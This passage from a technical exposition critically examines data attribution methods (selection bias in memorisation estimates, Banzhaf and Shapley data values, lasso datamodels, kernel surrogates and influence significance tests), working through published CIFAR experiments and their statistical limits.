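A pair that passes the threshold almost certainly has some effect, but the effect is probably smaller than its estimate. The difference in means is unbiased over all repetitions of the experiment. A threshold keeps only the repetitions in which the estimate came out high. With a standard error of 0.024 and a threshold of 0.15, the bias looks like this:

| True effect | Chance of passing | Average estimate when it passes |
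|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2% | 0.159 |
| 0.15 | 50% | 0.169 |
| 0.20 | 98% | 0.201 |

Large effects are hardly overstated, but an effect of 0.10 that passes is overstated by almost 60%. Pairs with such small effects rarely pass, but they can still make up a noticeable part of the list because they are much more common than pairs with large effects.

Feldman and Zhang measured the consequences of this bias. They ran the selection twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 new models each time, and got 1,095 and 1,062 pairs. About 82% of the pairs on each list were also on the other, and they chose the 0.15 threshold because of this agreement. A pair missing from one list isn't necessarily false, since a pair with a true effect of exactly 0.15 passes only half the time. With 4,000 models, the list shrank to 1,015 pairs, as expected if noise had been pushing more pairs above the threshold than below it.

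The overstatement is probably smaller than in the table. Around a threshold of 0.1, the estimates from the two runs differed by less than 0.015 on average, whereas two estimates with standard errors of 0.024 would typically differ by 0.028. The real standard errors were therefore about half the worst-case value of 0.024.

The engineer can remove the bias by using half of the models to select pairs and reporting the estimates from the other half. Feldman and Zhang ran a similar check on the selected pairs as a group. They trained 100 new models without any of the CIFAR-100 training images that appeared in a pair. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounted for nearly all of the overall loss in accuracy. Noise in the original estimates can't explain this drop, but the drop doesn't confirm any individual pair.

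### Banzhaf and Shapley values

People who want to price data or divide credit among its owners often use two formulas from cooperative game theory. Both start from a utility $U(S)$, usually the accuracy on held-out data of a model trained on subset $S$. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, give the Banzhaf value of example $i$ among $n$ examples as

$$\phi_{\text{Banzhaf}}(i) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus i}\big[U(S\cup i) - U(S)\big],$$

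where $N$ is the full training set. Every subset of the other examples has the same weight, just as if a coin toss had decided whether to include each one. The Banzhaf value is therefore $\tau(0.5)$, and the difference in means estimates it without bias when $p = 0.5$. Wang and Jia note that it also equals the coefficient in a datamodel fitted without regularisation at that value of $p$.

The Shapley value first averages the effect of adding $i$ over all subsets of a given size, and then averages over the sizes from 0 to $n-1$ with equal weight. Drawing $p$ at random between 0 and 1 before drawing the subset gives the same weights, so

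$$\phi_{\text{Shapley}}(i) = \int_0^1 \tau(p)\,dp.$$

Feldman and Zhang's estimate at half-sized subsets is closely related to the Banzhaf value, which weights all subsets equally, because most subsets contain about half of the examples. They use this argument to relate their estimate to the Shapley value, but the Shapley value gives all the subsets of three images combined as much weight as all the half-sized subsets combined.

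The two values can differ a lot when the training set contains copies. Suppose several interchangeable pictures each suffice to cause an effect. The score of each one, as a share of the full effect, is then:

| Copies in the training set | Leave-one-out | $\tau(0.7)$ | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.002 | 0.10 |

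With ten copies, only the Shapley value divides the whole effect among them. All four columns are correct, but they measure different quantities, so a confidence interval for one is not a confidence interval for another.

### Rankings under training noise

Wang and Jia ask which of these values gives the most stable ranking when training noise disturbs the utilities. They define a safety margin, the smallest disturbance that can reverse the order of two examples whose average effects differ by at least $\tau_0$ at every subset size. They measure the disturbance as the square root of the summed squared changes in utility over all $2^n$ subsets. For ten examples, the margin is $\tau_0$ for leave-one-out, about $5.8\,\tau_0$ for Shapley and $16\,\tau_0$ for Banzhaf. They prove that no other value in the broad family of semivalues has a larger margin than Banzhaf. Banzhaf weights all subsets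 equally, so there is no single subset where a small disturbance has an unusually large effect on the ranking.

Wang and Jia acknowledge as a limitation that the theorem concerns the worst possible disturbance. The theorem also assumes values computed from all the subsets. It doesn't give the probability that ordinary training noise will reverse a ranking estimated from a sample of subsets.

They also measured stability on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them mislabelled. For each method they used 50,000 training subsets, trained five models with different seeds on each, and computed five sets of values. Over 20 randomly chosen images, the average rank correlation between the sets was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf.

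Much of this gap may come from the estimators. Wang and Jia estimated Shapley values by permutation sampling, which adds the images one at a time in a random order and records how accuracy changes after each one. One ordering of 2,000 images uses 2,000 subsets and gives one measurement per image, so 50,000 subsets give each image only 25 measurements. The difference in means, which estimates the Banzhaf value, uses all 50,000 subsets for every image. If training noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, it adds an error of about $0.28\sigma$ to each Shapley estimate and $0.009\sigma$ to each Banzhaf estimate. Wang and Jia say the results depend on the estimators, and that they used the best known one for each value. They also proved that no way of drawing subsets makes a plain difference in means estimate the Shapley value, so the Banzhaf value has a real advantage for anyone who can train only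 a limited number of models.

The 0.856 also doesn't account for error from the choice of subsets, because all five sets of Banzhaf values used the same ones. Any such error was common to all five and raised their agreement. A test with new subsets as well as new seeds would be fairer.

A more stable ranking isn't always more useful. Wang and Jia mislabelled 10% of the examples in each of 13 datasets, then flagged the 10% with the lowest values. On CIFAR-10, 22% of the examples flagged by Banzhaf value were mislabelled, compared with 15% for Shapley and 9% for leave-one-out. Random guessing would give 10%. Banzhaf did better than Shapley on eight of the 13 datasets, tied on one and did worse on four.

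Wang and Jia proved that the probability that any Banzhaf estimate is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $5n\,e^{-m\varepsilon^2/32}$. By this bound, getting all 50,000 values within 0.16 with 95% confidence requires about 19,300 models. The bell-curve formula with a Bonferroni correction gives about 930, so the bound is safe but too loose for planning an experiment.

### Intervals for data Shapley values

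Permutation sampling also allows confidence intervals. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) includes a bound on the number of random orderings needed for a given error. Solved for the error, it gives an interval for one example's Shapley value, with confidence $1-\delta$ after $M$ orderings:

$$\hat\phi \pm r\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2M}}.$$

Here $r$ is the width of the range of possible effects the example can have on accuracy. Without further knowledge, that range is −1 to 1, so $r = 2$. The 25 orderings in Wang and Jia's experiment would then give a 95% interval of ±0.54. Shapley values add up to the accuracy of the full model, so the average value of 2,000 images is at most 0.0005, and the interval is far too wide to be useful. The standard deviation of the measured effects divided by $\sqrt{M}$ gives a much narrower approximate interval,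 which also accounts for training noise if each ordering uses fresh seeds.

Both intervals are for a fixed dataset. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) instead treats an example's Shapley value as a random variable that depends on which other data were collected. Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, apply a similar idea to data providers, such as hospitals that share a new random batch of 500 patient records for each request. They redraw every provider's batch many times, estimate the Shapley values each time, and report the mean and variance for each provider.

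The mean and variance can be used to estimate uncertainty about both the long-run average and the value of a single batch. Suppose 100 redraws give a hospital an average value of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The 95% interval for its long-run average is about 0.036 to 0.044, but the value of a single batch will often fall anywhere between 0 and 0.08. Jia and Pei point out that with a limited number of orderings, the measured variance also includes permutation-sampling error, which makes a hospital's contribution look less stable than it is. The interval for the average is still valid because it should include that error.

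The validation set can also shift the values. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, found that for nearest-neighbour classifiers, adding noise to the validation set moved the Shapley values of the training examples towards zero. An interval computed with one validation set doesn't account for this shift, however many orderings are used.

Even precise values do not always determine which data to use. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) considers tests that use Shapley values to decide which of two subsets would train the better model. Without assumptions about the utility, such tests can do no better than random guessing, and neither can tests that use leave-one-out or Banzhaf values. There are $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets but only $n$ values, so two utilities can have the same values but differ on which subset is better.

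## Datamodels: what the coefficients of a surrogate model do and do not measure

A datamodel predicts what a network would output on one query after training on a given subset of the data. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park et al., 2022) found that a linear formula with one coefficient per training example predicts these outputs well, even for deep networks. Under ideal conditions, each coefficient measures an average effect of its example on the output. This average can be far from the example's leave-one-out influence, and the usual way of fitting the formula changes the coefficients further.

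### How to build a datamodel

For one query, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random subset that contains a fixed share $p$ of the training images. Write $x_i = 1$ if image $i$ is in the subset and $x_i = 0$ if it isn't.
2. Train a network from scratch on the subset and record its output $y$ on the query.
3. Repeat with new subsets until there are $m$ pairs of subset and output.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts $y$ from the $x_i$.

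Ilyas and colleagues use the margin as the output. The margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so it is positive when the network is right. They preferred it to a right-or-wrong output because the networks were either always right or always wrong on more than 30% of CIFAR-10 test images, and a regression on those images would have no variation to explain.

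The regression is a *lasso*. It chooses the coefficients $\theta_i$ and the intercept $\theta_0$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(y_j - \theta_0 - \sum_i \theta_i x_{ji}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\theta_i|.$$

The second term penalizes large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. For each query, Ilyas and colleagues tried 100 values of $\lambda$ and kept the one whose formula best predicted the outputs of 50,000 held-out networks. They then refitted the formula to all the networks.

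For CIFAR-10 they trained more than three million small convolutional networks:

| Share of images, $p$ | Images per subset | Networks trained | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 1,500,000 | 71.6% |
| 20% | 10,000 | 750,000 | 81.6% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 300,000 | 89.6% |
| 75% | 37,500 | 600,000 | 91.8% |

At $p = 0.5$ each network took 17 seconds to train on one GPU, so a machine with eight GPUs can train all 300,000 in about a week. The same networks can be used for every test image, and only the regression has to be repeated. However, Ilyas and colleagues point out that reusing the networks makes the errors in different datamodels correlated. A network with an unusually high margin on one picture of a dog is likely to have a high margin on other pictures of dogs too, so datamodels for similar queries tend to have similar errors.

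To test the predictions, they drew new half-sized subsets, trained 100 networks on each and averaged the margins. The correlation between predicted and actual averages was above 0.99. The datamodels also predicted the effect of removing chosen groups from the full training set, though they had not been fitted for that task. Over groups of 10 to 1,280 images, chosen in several ways, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a dataset of satellite photographs.

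The largest coefficients also help identify training images that affect predictions. Ilyas and colleagues used them to look for a small set of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify a given test image. For about half of 300 test images, they estimated that removing 250 or fewer training images would be enough. When they retrained networks without the estimated number of images, only 67% of the test images were misclassified, but removing 20% more training images raised this to 92%.

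### What the best linear fit equals

Suppose each example enters a subset independently with probability $p$, and the engineer can afford so many runs that the regression has no sampling error and needs no penalty. Because the $x_i$ are independent, each coefficient depends only on how its own example varies with the output:

$$\theta_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_i)} = \frac{p(1-p)\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x_i=1]-\mathbb{E}[y\mid x_i=0]\big)}{p(1-p)} = \tau(p).$$

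This is the average marginal effect at $p$, which a difference in means also estimates, and the result holds however the examples interact.

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, derive the same result in a way that also gives the size of the prediction error. Let $f(x)$ be the output after training on subset $x$, averaged over seeds. A Fourier series writes a sound wave as a sum of pure tones, and Saunshi and colleagues write $f$ as a sum with one term for every possible group $S$ of training examples:

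$$f(x) = \sum_S \hat f_S\,\phi_S(x), \qquad \phi_S(x) = \prod_{i\in S}\frac{x_i-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The term for the empty group is a constant, terms for single examples are linear in $x$, and terms for larger groups represent interactions. Over random subsets, different $\phi_S$ are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, so the best linear fit keeps the constant and the single-example terms and drops the others. The coefficient of example $i$ is $\theta_i = \hat f_{\{i\}}/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The fit's average squared error, called the residual error, is the sum of $\hat f_S^2$ over all groups of two or more.

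Saunshi and colleagues also show how to estimate the residual error without fitting a datamodel. For each random subset $x$, the engineer makes a partner $x'$ by keeping each example's status (in or out) with probability $\rho$ and redrawing it otherwise. The average product of the two outputs, called the noise stability, is

$$h(\rho) = \mathbb{E}[f(x)f(x')] = B_0 + B_1\rho + B_2\rho^2 + \dots,$$

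where $B_k$ is the sum of $\hat f_S^2$ over groups of exactly $k$ examples. The total of all the $B_k$ is $h(1)$, the constant's share is $h(0)$, and the slope of $h$ at zero is $B_1$. The residual error is therefore $h(1)-h(0)-h'(0)$. According to Saunshi and colleagues, the number of subsets their method needs doesn't grow with the size of the training set, whereas fitting a datamodel takes a number proportional to it.

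Training noise can bias this estimate. If the engineer trains once on a subset and squares the output to estimate $h(1)$, the noise variance counts as residual error. Saunshi and colleagues suggest averaging 10 to 50 runs per subset. Multiplying the outputs of two runs on the same subset with different seeds would remove the bias with fewer runs.

They offer noise stability as a reason to expect linear datamodels to work. If changing part of the training set changes the output only a little, $h(\rho)$ is close to $h(1)$, and they prove that

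$$\frac{\text{residual error}}{h(1)} \le \frac{1-h(\rho)/h(1)}{1-\rho^2}.$$

For about 44% of 1,000 test images, the ratio $h(\rho)/h(1)$ was above 0.9. With $\rho = 0.05$, that limits the residual error to about 10% of $h(1)$. But $h(1)$ is the average squared output, and most of it may come from the constant term, so the ratio can be high simply because the output hardly depends on the subset. For example, if a query's margin averages 6 and has a standard deviation of 1 across subsets, the ratio is at least $36/37 \approx 0.97$, even if the linear terms explain none of the variation.

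### Two copies of one picture

Suppose the training set holds two copies of the murky dog-and-fish picture, and the classifier outputs 1 ("fish") if the subset contains at least one of them and 0 otherwise. A copy changes the output only when the other is missing, so each coefficient is $1-p$, which is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.1 at $p = 0.9$. The leave-one-out influence of each copy is 0.

| | True output | Datamodel at $p=0.5$ | Datamodel at $p=0.9$ |
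|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies in the subset | 1 | 1.25 | 1.01 |
| One copy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Neither copy | 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Drop after removing one of two | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drop after removing both | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

An engineer who interprets the coefficient as leave-one-out influence will conclude that deleting one copy would correct the mistake halfway, when it would have no effect. Raising $p$ to 0.9 brings the coefficient closer to leave-one-out influence, but the datamodel then predicts that deleting both copies would lower the output by 0.2, when the true drop is 1.

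The datamodel at $p = 0.5$ exactly predicts the effect of deleting both copies only because there are two. With $k$ interchangeable copies, each coefficient is $(1-p)^{k-1}$, so the predicted effect of removing all of them is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, while the true effect is always 1.

| Copies removed | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.2$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.75$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
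| 3 | 2.43 | 1.92 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 3.87 | 1.34 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For ten copies, the best of these values is $p = 0.2$. This fits a hypothesis of Ilyas and colleagues that small subsets are better for finding the effects of large groups, and large subsets for finding those of small groups. They tested it in a simulation with 125 training points, in which groups of points shared a feature. The rarer the feature, the higher the value of $p$ at which datamodels best predicted the effect of removing the whole group. For one of their test images, the datamodel at $p = 0.1$ also found a set of near-duplicates that the datamodel at $p = 0.5$ missed. If there were ten such copies and any one were enough to produce the full effect, each would have a coefficient of 0.39 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.002 at $p = 0.5$.

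Interactions can also hide an effect completely. If the classifier predicts "fish" only when exactly one of two pictures is in the subset, each picture's coefficient is $1-2p$, which is zero at $p = 0.5$. Adding or removing either picture always changes the prediction, but the increases and decreases cancel.

### When coefficients match leave-one-out influence

Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, derive a general formula for the gap between coefficients and effects at the full training set. They treat each example, or each group of examples, as having an adjustable weight and expand the output around the point where all the weights are 1. If third-order effects are small, the coefficient is

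$$\theta_i \approx g_i - (1-p)\sum_j H_{ij} + \frac{1-2p}{2}H_{ii}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the output with respect to the weight of example $i$, which is what an influence function estimates, and $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which that slope changes with the weight of example $j$. For the two copies, $g_i = 0$ and $H_{12} = -1$, while $H_{ii} = 0 $ if the output is $w_1 + w_2 - w_1w_2$. The formula then gives the correct value, $1-p$. The gap depends on the sum of an example's interactions, so many weak interactions can matter as much as one strong one.

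Zhang and colleagues also compared coefficients with leave-one-out retraining, using a logistic regression on the Wisconsin Breast Cancer dataset with 455 training points and one test point. They retrained the model without each training point in turn, and they fitted an ordinary linear regression to the results of training on 1,000 subsets of 430 points. The correlation with the leave-one-out effects was 0.98 for the coefficients and 0.97 for influence functions.

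Those conditions are about as favourable as possible. The penalised logistic regression has a single best solution, so there is no training noise. Each subset contains about 95% of the data, so $1-p$ is very small, and there are more than twice as many subsets as training points. With only one test point, the experiment gives little information about how much the agreement varies between queries. It confirms that coefficients can match leave-one-out influence, but it isn't evidence that they do for deep networks trained on half of the data.

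### What a lasso zero means

The lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and sets it to zero if it would cross over. Saunshi and colleagues derive this for independently drawn examples and unlimited runs. In terms of the unpenalised coefficient $\theta_i$, their result is

$$\theta_i^{\text{lasso}} = \mathrm{sign}(\theta_i)\,\max\!\big(|\theta_i| - t,\; 0\big), \qquad t = \frac{\lambda}{2p(1-p)}.$$

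If the murky picture has a true coefficient of 0.03, a threshold of $t = 0.02$ shrinks the estimate to 0.01 and a threshold of 0.04 shrinks it to 0, although the picture's effect on the classifier is the same in both cases. At $p = 0.5$ the threshold is $2\lambda$, so these thresholds correspond to $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.02$. Ilyas and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ up to 0.01 for CIFAR-10 test images, which allows thresholds up to 0.02 under the objective printed in their paper.

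Small effects below the threshold can add up. If 100 pictures each raise the margin by 0.015, a lasso with a threshold of 0.02 sets all their coefficients to zero and predicts that removing them would change nothing, when it could actually lower the margin by 1.5. Coefficients for different queries aren't directly comparable, because each query has its own $\lambda$. The same picture could have a coefficient of 0.01 for one query and zero for another just because the penalties differ.

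The zero coefficients in datamodels seem to be right on average. Ilyas and colleagues removed up to 2,560 randomly chosen images with zero coefficients, and the margins hardly changed. This rules out a large total effect, but individual effects could still cancel. If half of the zero-coefficient images raised the margin by 0.005 each and the other half lowered it by as much, removing 2,560 of them at random would typically change it by only about 0.25.

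Shrinkage also means that an ordinary confidence interval around a lasso coefficient is centred in the wrong place. Debiasing methods from statistics can correct for this. Ilyas and colleagues give no intervals and list them as future work.

### More pictures than networks

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a datamodel has 50,000 coefficients. With fewer networks than that, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the results perfectly. Suppose the engineer trains two classifiers, one on pictures A and B with an output of 1.0, and one on B and C with an output of 0.4. Leaving out the intercept for simplicity, the regression has two equations for three unknowns:

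$$\theta_A + \theta_B = 1.0, \qquad \theta_B + \theta_C = 0.4.$$

The coefficients for A, B and C could be 0.6, 0.4 and 0, or 1.0, 0 and 0.4, or countless other combinations. A lasso with a very small penalty gives the first because its absolute values have the smallest sum. Picture C therefore has a coefficient of zero, but neither run provides evidence that C doesn't matter.

Using the lasso is reasonable if only a few pictures affect the query, because it can then find them with far fewer networks than pictures. If thousands of pictures have small effects, it can't recover them all, because a lasso fitted to 10,000 networks generally has at most 10,000 nonzero coefficients. A difference in means has no such limit because it estimates each picture's effect separately, but each estimate is very noisy when there are few networks.

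With more networks than pictures, the unpenalised regression has a unique solution, but that solution may predict poorly. Ilyas and colleagues found that an unpenalised fit to 300,000 networks predicted new outputs worse than a well-tuned lasso fitted to 10,000. The unpenalised fit does worse because small errors in its 50,000 coefficients add up. With $m$ networks and $d$ coefficients, these errors increase the squared prediction error by roughly $d/(m-d)$ times the noise variance.

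The size of this error depends on how much of the variance in the outputs comes from training noise. Vary and colleagues' median ratio of 3.43 for CIFAR-10 implies that the seed accounts for about 77% of the variance and the choice of subset for 23%. If the same holds here, an unpenalised fit to 100,000 networks would have an estimation error equal to 77% of the variance, over three times the share that the subset could explain. With 300,000 networks, the error would fall to about 15% of the variance, still more than half of that share.

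### Subsets of a fixed size

Saunshi and colleagues assume that each example enters a subset independently, and they describe this as the setting for datamodels. Ilyas and colleagues actually gave every subset the same number of images, which leaves one feature of the coefficients undetermined. If every subset contains $k$ images, adding a constant $c$ to all the coefficients raises each prediction by $ck$. Lowering the intercept by $ck$ cancels this exactly:

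$$\theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i x_i = (\theta_0 - ck) + \sum_i(\theta_i + c)\,x_i \qquad\text{whenever } \sum_i x_i = k.$$

Same-sized subsets cannot determine the right value of $c$, however many are used, so the fitted value depends on the penalty. A lasso with an unpenalised intercept uses the shift that minimises the sum of the absolute coefficients, which puts their median at zero. A coefficient of zero then means that a picture has about the same effect as a typical picture, whatever that effect is.

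The shift cancels in the difference between two coefficients, so the engineer can still tell which of two pictures matters more and by how much. It doesn't cancel when the engineer predicts the effect of deleting pictures, because deletion changes the size of the training set. If a typical picture raises the margin by 0.001 and the datamodel omits this effect, the prediction for deleting 1,280 pictures is off by 1.28.

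The problem is probably worst for small subsets. Increasing the training subset from 10% to 20% of CIFAR-10 raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, or 0.002 points per added image. Increasing it from 50% to 75% raised accuracy by 2.2 points, less than a tenth as much per image. At $p = 0.5$ the missing constant seems to be small, since removing thousands of images with zero coefficients barely changed the margins.

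Ilyas and colleagues overlook this issue in a proof that links datamodels to the difference in means. They divide by $n$ instead of $n-1$ when calculating how often two images appear in the same subset. With the correct value, the matrix they then invert has no inverse. The link still holds for the solution whose coefficients sum to zero, apart from a small change in a factor close to 1.

The engineer can avoid the problem by including each picture independently with probability $p = 0.5$. With 50,000 pictures, the subset sizes then have a mean of 25,000 and a standard deviation of about 112. Over 300,000 networks, this variation is enough to estimate the common shift accurately.

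### Accurate predictions, inaccurate coefficients

Ilyas and colleagues calculated the correlation of above 0.99 over all test images together. Some images have much higher margins than others, so the correlation could be this high even if the coefficients were wrong. Suppose the average margin has a standard deviation of 3 across test images, while changing the subset moves each image's margin by only 0.4. A formula that predicted each image's average margin, whatever the subset, would have a correlation of 0.99.

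The datamodels do better than that. Plots for three individual test images show that predicted and actual margins also rise and fall together when only the subset changes. In an appendix, Ilyas and colleagues report correlations averaged over test images, and these are much lower:

| Method | Networks | Output | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 25,000 | Right or wrong | 0.028 |
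| Difference in means | 100,000 | Right or wrong | 0.053 |
| Difference in means | 100,000 | Margin | 0.213 |
| Lasso | 100,000 | Margin | 0.320 |

Training noise explains part of the gap between 0.320 and 0.99. The appendix comparison appears to use outputs of single networks, not averages over 100 networks. If the choice of subset accounts for only 23% of the variance, even a perfect prediction of the average output would correlate with a single network's output at about 0.48.

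The last two rows use the same output and the same number of networks. The lasso predicts better than the difference in means because shrinking the coefficients removes more noise from their sum than it adds in bias. But shrinking also biases the coefficients towards zero, while the difference in means is almost unbiased, so the lasso can be the worse choice for someone who wants an unbiased estimate of one picture's effect.

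A datamodel can also predict well on most subsets and still be badly wrong in the case that matters. At $p = 0.9$, the datamodel for two copies of the murky picture has a typical error of only 0.09, because 99% of random subsets contain at least one copy. But it explains just 18% of the variance in the output. Its prediction is off by 0.81 when both copies are missing, which is the case the engineer would ask about before deleting both.

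The removal experiments are better evidence about the coefficients, because they test changes to the full training set. But each removed group contained at least 10 images, so the results concern sums of coefficients, in which individual errors can cancel. A correlation would also be the same if every coefficient were half as large as it should be.

Datamodels can still be good at predicting outputs. Ilyas and colleagues built them for this purpose, which they explicitly distinguish from measuring the effect of each training example. Bias in a single coefficient hardly matters to an engineer who wants to predict how the classifier would behave if trained on a new random half of the data. Datamodels are also useful for finding groups of images to investigate, as long as the engineer retrains without those images before claiming that they caused an error.

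### Kernel surrogates

If the goal is prediction, the surrogate doesn't have to be linear. Zhang and colleagues replace the linear formula with kernel ridge regression, which predicts similar outputs for similar subsets. They measure the similarity of two subsets by

$$k(x,x') = e^{-\gamma\,\|x-x'\|^2},$$

where $\|x-x'\|^2$ is the number of items that are in one subset but not the other, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with that number. The prediction for a new subset is a weighted sum of its similarities to the subsets already tried. Such a formula can represent interactions. With enough data it could learn that the classifier answers "fish" with one or two copies of the murky picture and not with none.

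Zhang and colleagues apply the method to "tasks", which can be groups of training data, example prompts given to a language model or separate skills in reinforcement learning. To save compute, they approximate the network as linear in its parameters around its starting point and solve a much smaller problem for each subset instead of retraining. The approximation's average relative error was between 0.4% and 2.4% in four settings.

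They compare surrogates by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs over subsets. These are the means and standard deviations over five runs:

| Setting | Linear surrogate | Kernel surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, 25 groups of equations | 0.18 ± 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.12 |
| Modular quadratic, 25 groups of equations | 0.44 ± 0.09 | 0.52 ± 0.08 |
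| Film-review sentiment, 50 example prompts | 0.33 ± 0.05 | 0.37 ± 0.02 |
| Coin-flip puzzles, 50 example prompts | 0.43 ± 0.05 | 0.54 ± 0.01 |
| Robot control, 10 skills | 0.76 ± 0.04 | 0.80 ± 0.04 |

The kernel surrogate has the higher mean in every row, but only the coin-flip difference is clear. If the runs are independent, that difference is almost five standard errors, compared with a little over two for addition and about one and a half for the other three. Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 subsets in the arithmetic and robot experiments and used 40 for fitting, which apparently leaves only ten for each rank correlation.

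A linear surrogate did badly in a separate experiment on the quadratic task, where its LDS fell to 0.01 as ordinary training went on and the loss became more sharply curved. The score stayed roughly constant with two training methods that limit the curvature. Zhang and colleagues report that the kernel surrogate remained accurate under all three training methods.

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues claim a 25% higher correlation with leave-one-out effects, but they report the LDS instead in the experiments behind that figure. They do compare the linear surrogate and influence functions directly with leave-one-out retraining on the breast cancer data, but they don't test the kernel this way.

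A kernel surrogate also has no coefficient for each example. To score an item, Zhang and colleagues average the surrogate's predictions over random subsets that contain it. If $g$ is the surrogate and items enter subsets independently, this average is

$$\mathbb{E}[g(x)\mid x_i=1] = \mathbb{E}[g(x)] + (1-p)\,\tau_g(p),$$

where $\tau_g(p)$ is the item's average marginal effect on the surrogate's predictions. The other quantities are the same for every item, so ranking items by this score is the same as ranking them by $\tau_g(p)$. The kernel can improve the estimate of that effect, but the score still averages over the interactions that the kernel has learned. Even if the surrogate predicted every output correctly, each of the two murky pictures would have an average marginal effect of $1-p$ and a leave-one-out influence of zero.

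## Confidence intervals and p-values for surrogate coefficients

Ilyas and colleagues published their datamodels without confidence intervals or p-values. Mehrabi and Rossi (2023), in *A Model-free Closeness-of-influence Test for Features in Supervised Learning*, added a significance test for whether two training images have the same influence on a query. This is a narrower question than whether a training image matters.

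### Testing whether two pictures have equal influence

Suppose the engineer wants to compare the murky dog-and-fish picture $i$ with an ordinary picture of a fish, $j$. Mehrabi and Rossi call the influence of two pictures symmetric if using one in place of the other never changes the distribution of the output. Their null hypothesis allows a tolerance $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(P(y\mid x),\,P(y\mid x^{\text{swap}})\big)\Big] \le \tau.$$

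Here $x$ records which pictures are in the training subset, and $x^{\text{swap}}$ is the same record with the entries for $i$ and $j$ exchanged. The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, $\tau = 0$ means that the two coefficients are equal, but the definition doesn't assume a linear model.

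The test needs no special training runs. It splits $n$ existing runs into two halves, pairs each run in the first half with one in the second, and falsifies the records of the second half by exchanging the entries for $i$ and $j$. It then computes a score for every run. The test statistic $U$ is the share of pairs in which the run with the true record scores at least as high as the run with the false one. If the two pictures are interchangeable, nobody could tell the false records from true ones, and $U$ should be close to 1/2. The p-value is 1 if $|U-\tfrac12| \le \tau$, and otherwise

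$$p = \min\Big(1,\; 2\exp\big[-n\big(|U-\tfrac12|-\tau\big)^2\big]\Big).$$

With this formula, the chance of a false rejection at level $\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$ for any number of runs, no matter how the network's output depends on its training data. The guarantee requires that swapping two entries leaves the distribution of subsets unchanged, which holds for random subsets of a fixed size.

Mehrabi and Rossi used 310,000 published CIFAR-10 runs, each trained on a random half of the images. The datamodels were estimated from the first 300,000 runs, and the tests used the other 10,000. The score was the squared error of the datamodel's prediction. They ran 2,000 tests with $\tau=0$, 20 for each combination of two classes, always with a photograph of a dog as the query. At a target false discovery rate of 20%, they reported three findings, all with a p-value of $5\times10^{-5}$ and all involving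 the same dog. In each case, one training picture looked more like the dog than the other, which they consider a sign that the findings are right.

Three findings out of 2,000 is very weak evidence that the other pairs have equal influence. If the lasso gives both pictures a coefficient of zero, exchanging them doesn't alter any prediction, so the test has no power. It has little power for small differences either. Suppose the datamodel is correct and its errors follow a bell curve. To produce $p = 5\times10^{-5}$, the effects of the two pictures would have to differ by about 0.66 standard deviations of the prediction error. A direct comparison between the roughly 2,500 runs that include only $i$ and the 2,500 that include only $j$ would reach the same p-value with a difference of 0.11. (These calculations, and the check below, follow from the definitions in the paper but are not in it.)

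The three findings may also be a single finding. When exchanging two pictures hardly changes the scores, $U$ mostly compares the prediction errors of the first 5,000 test runs with those of the last 5,000. That comparison is the same for every pair of pictures tested on the same query, so these pairs would get almost the same p-value. Three equal p-values for one dog fit this explanation well. Chance would rarely make the two halves differ so much, but a small change in training conditions partway through could. Computing $U$ without exchanging any pictures would test this explanation. If $U$ is still far from 1/2, the result isn't evidence about the pair.

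### Correcting the lasso's bias

An engineer who wants an interval for one picture's effect has to undo the lasso's shrinkage. The standard method, the debiased lasso, comes from several groups of statisticians, including Javanmard and Montanari (2013), in *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Regression*. They add a correction to the fitted coefficients $\hat\theta$:

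$$\tilde\theta = \hat\theta + \frac{1}{m}\,M X^{\top}(y - X\hat\theta).$$

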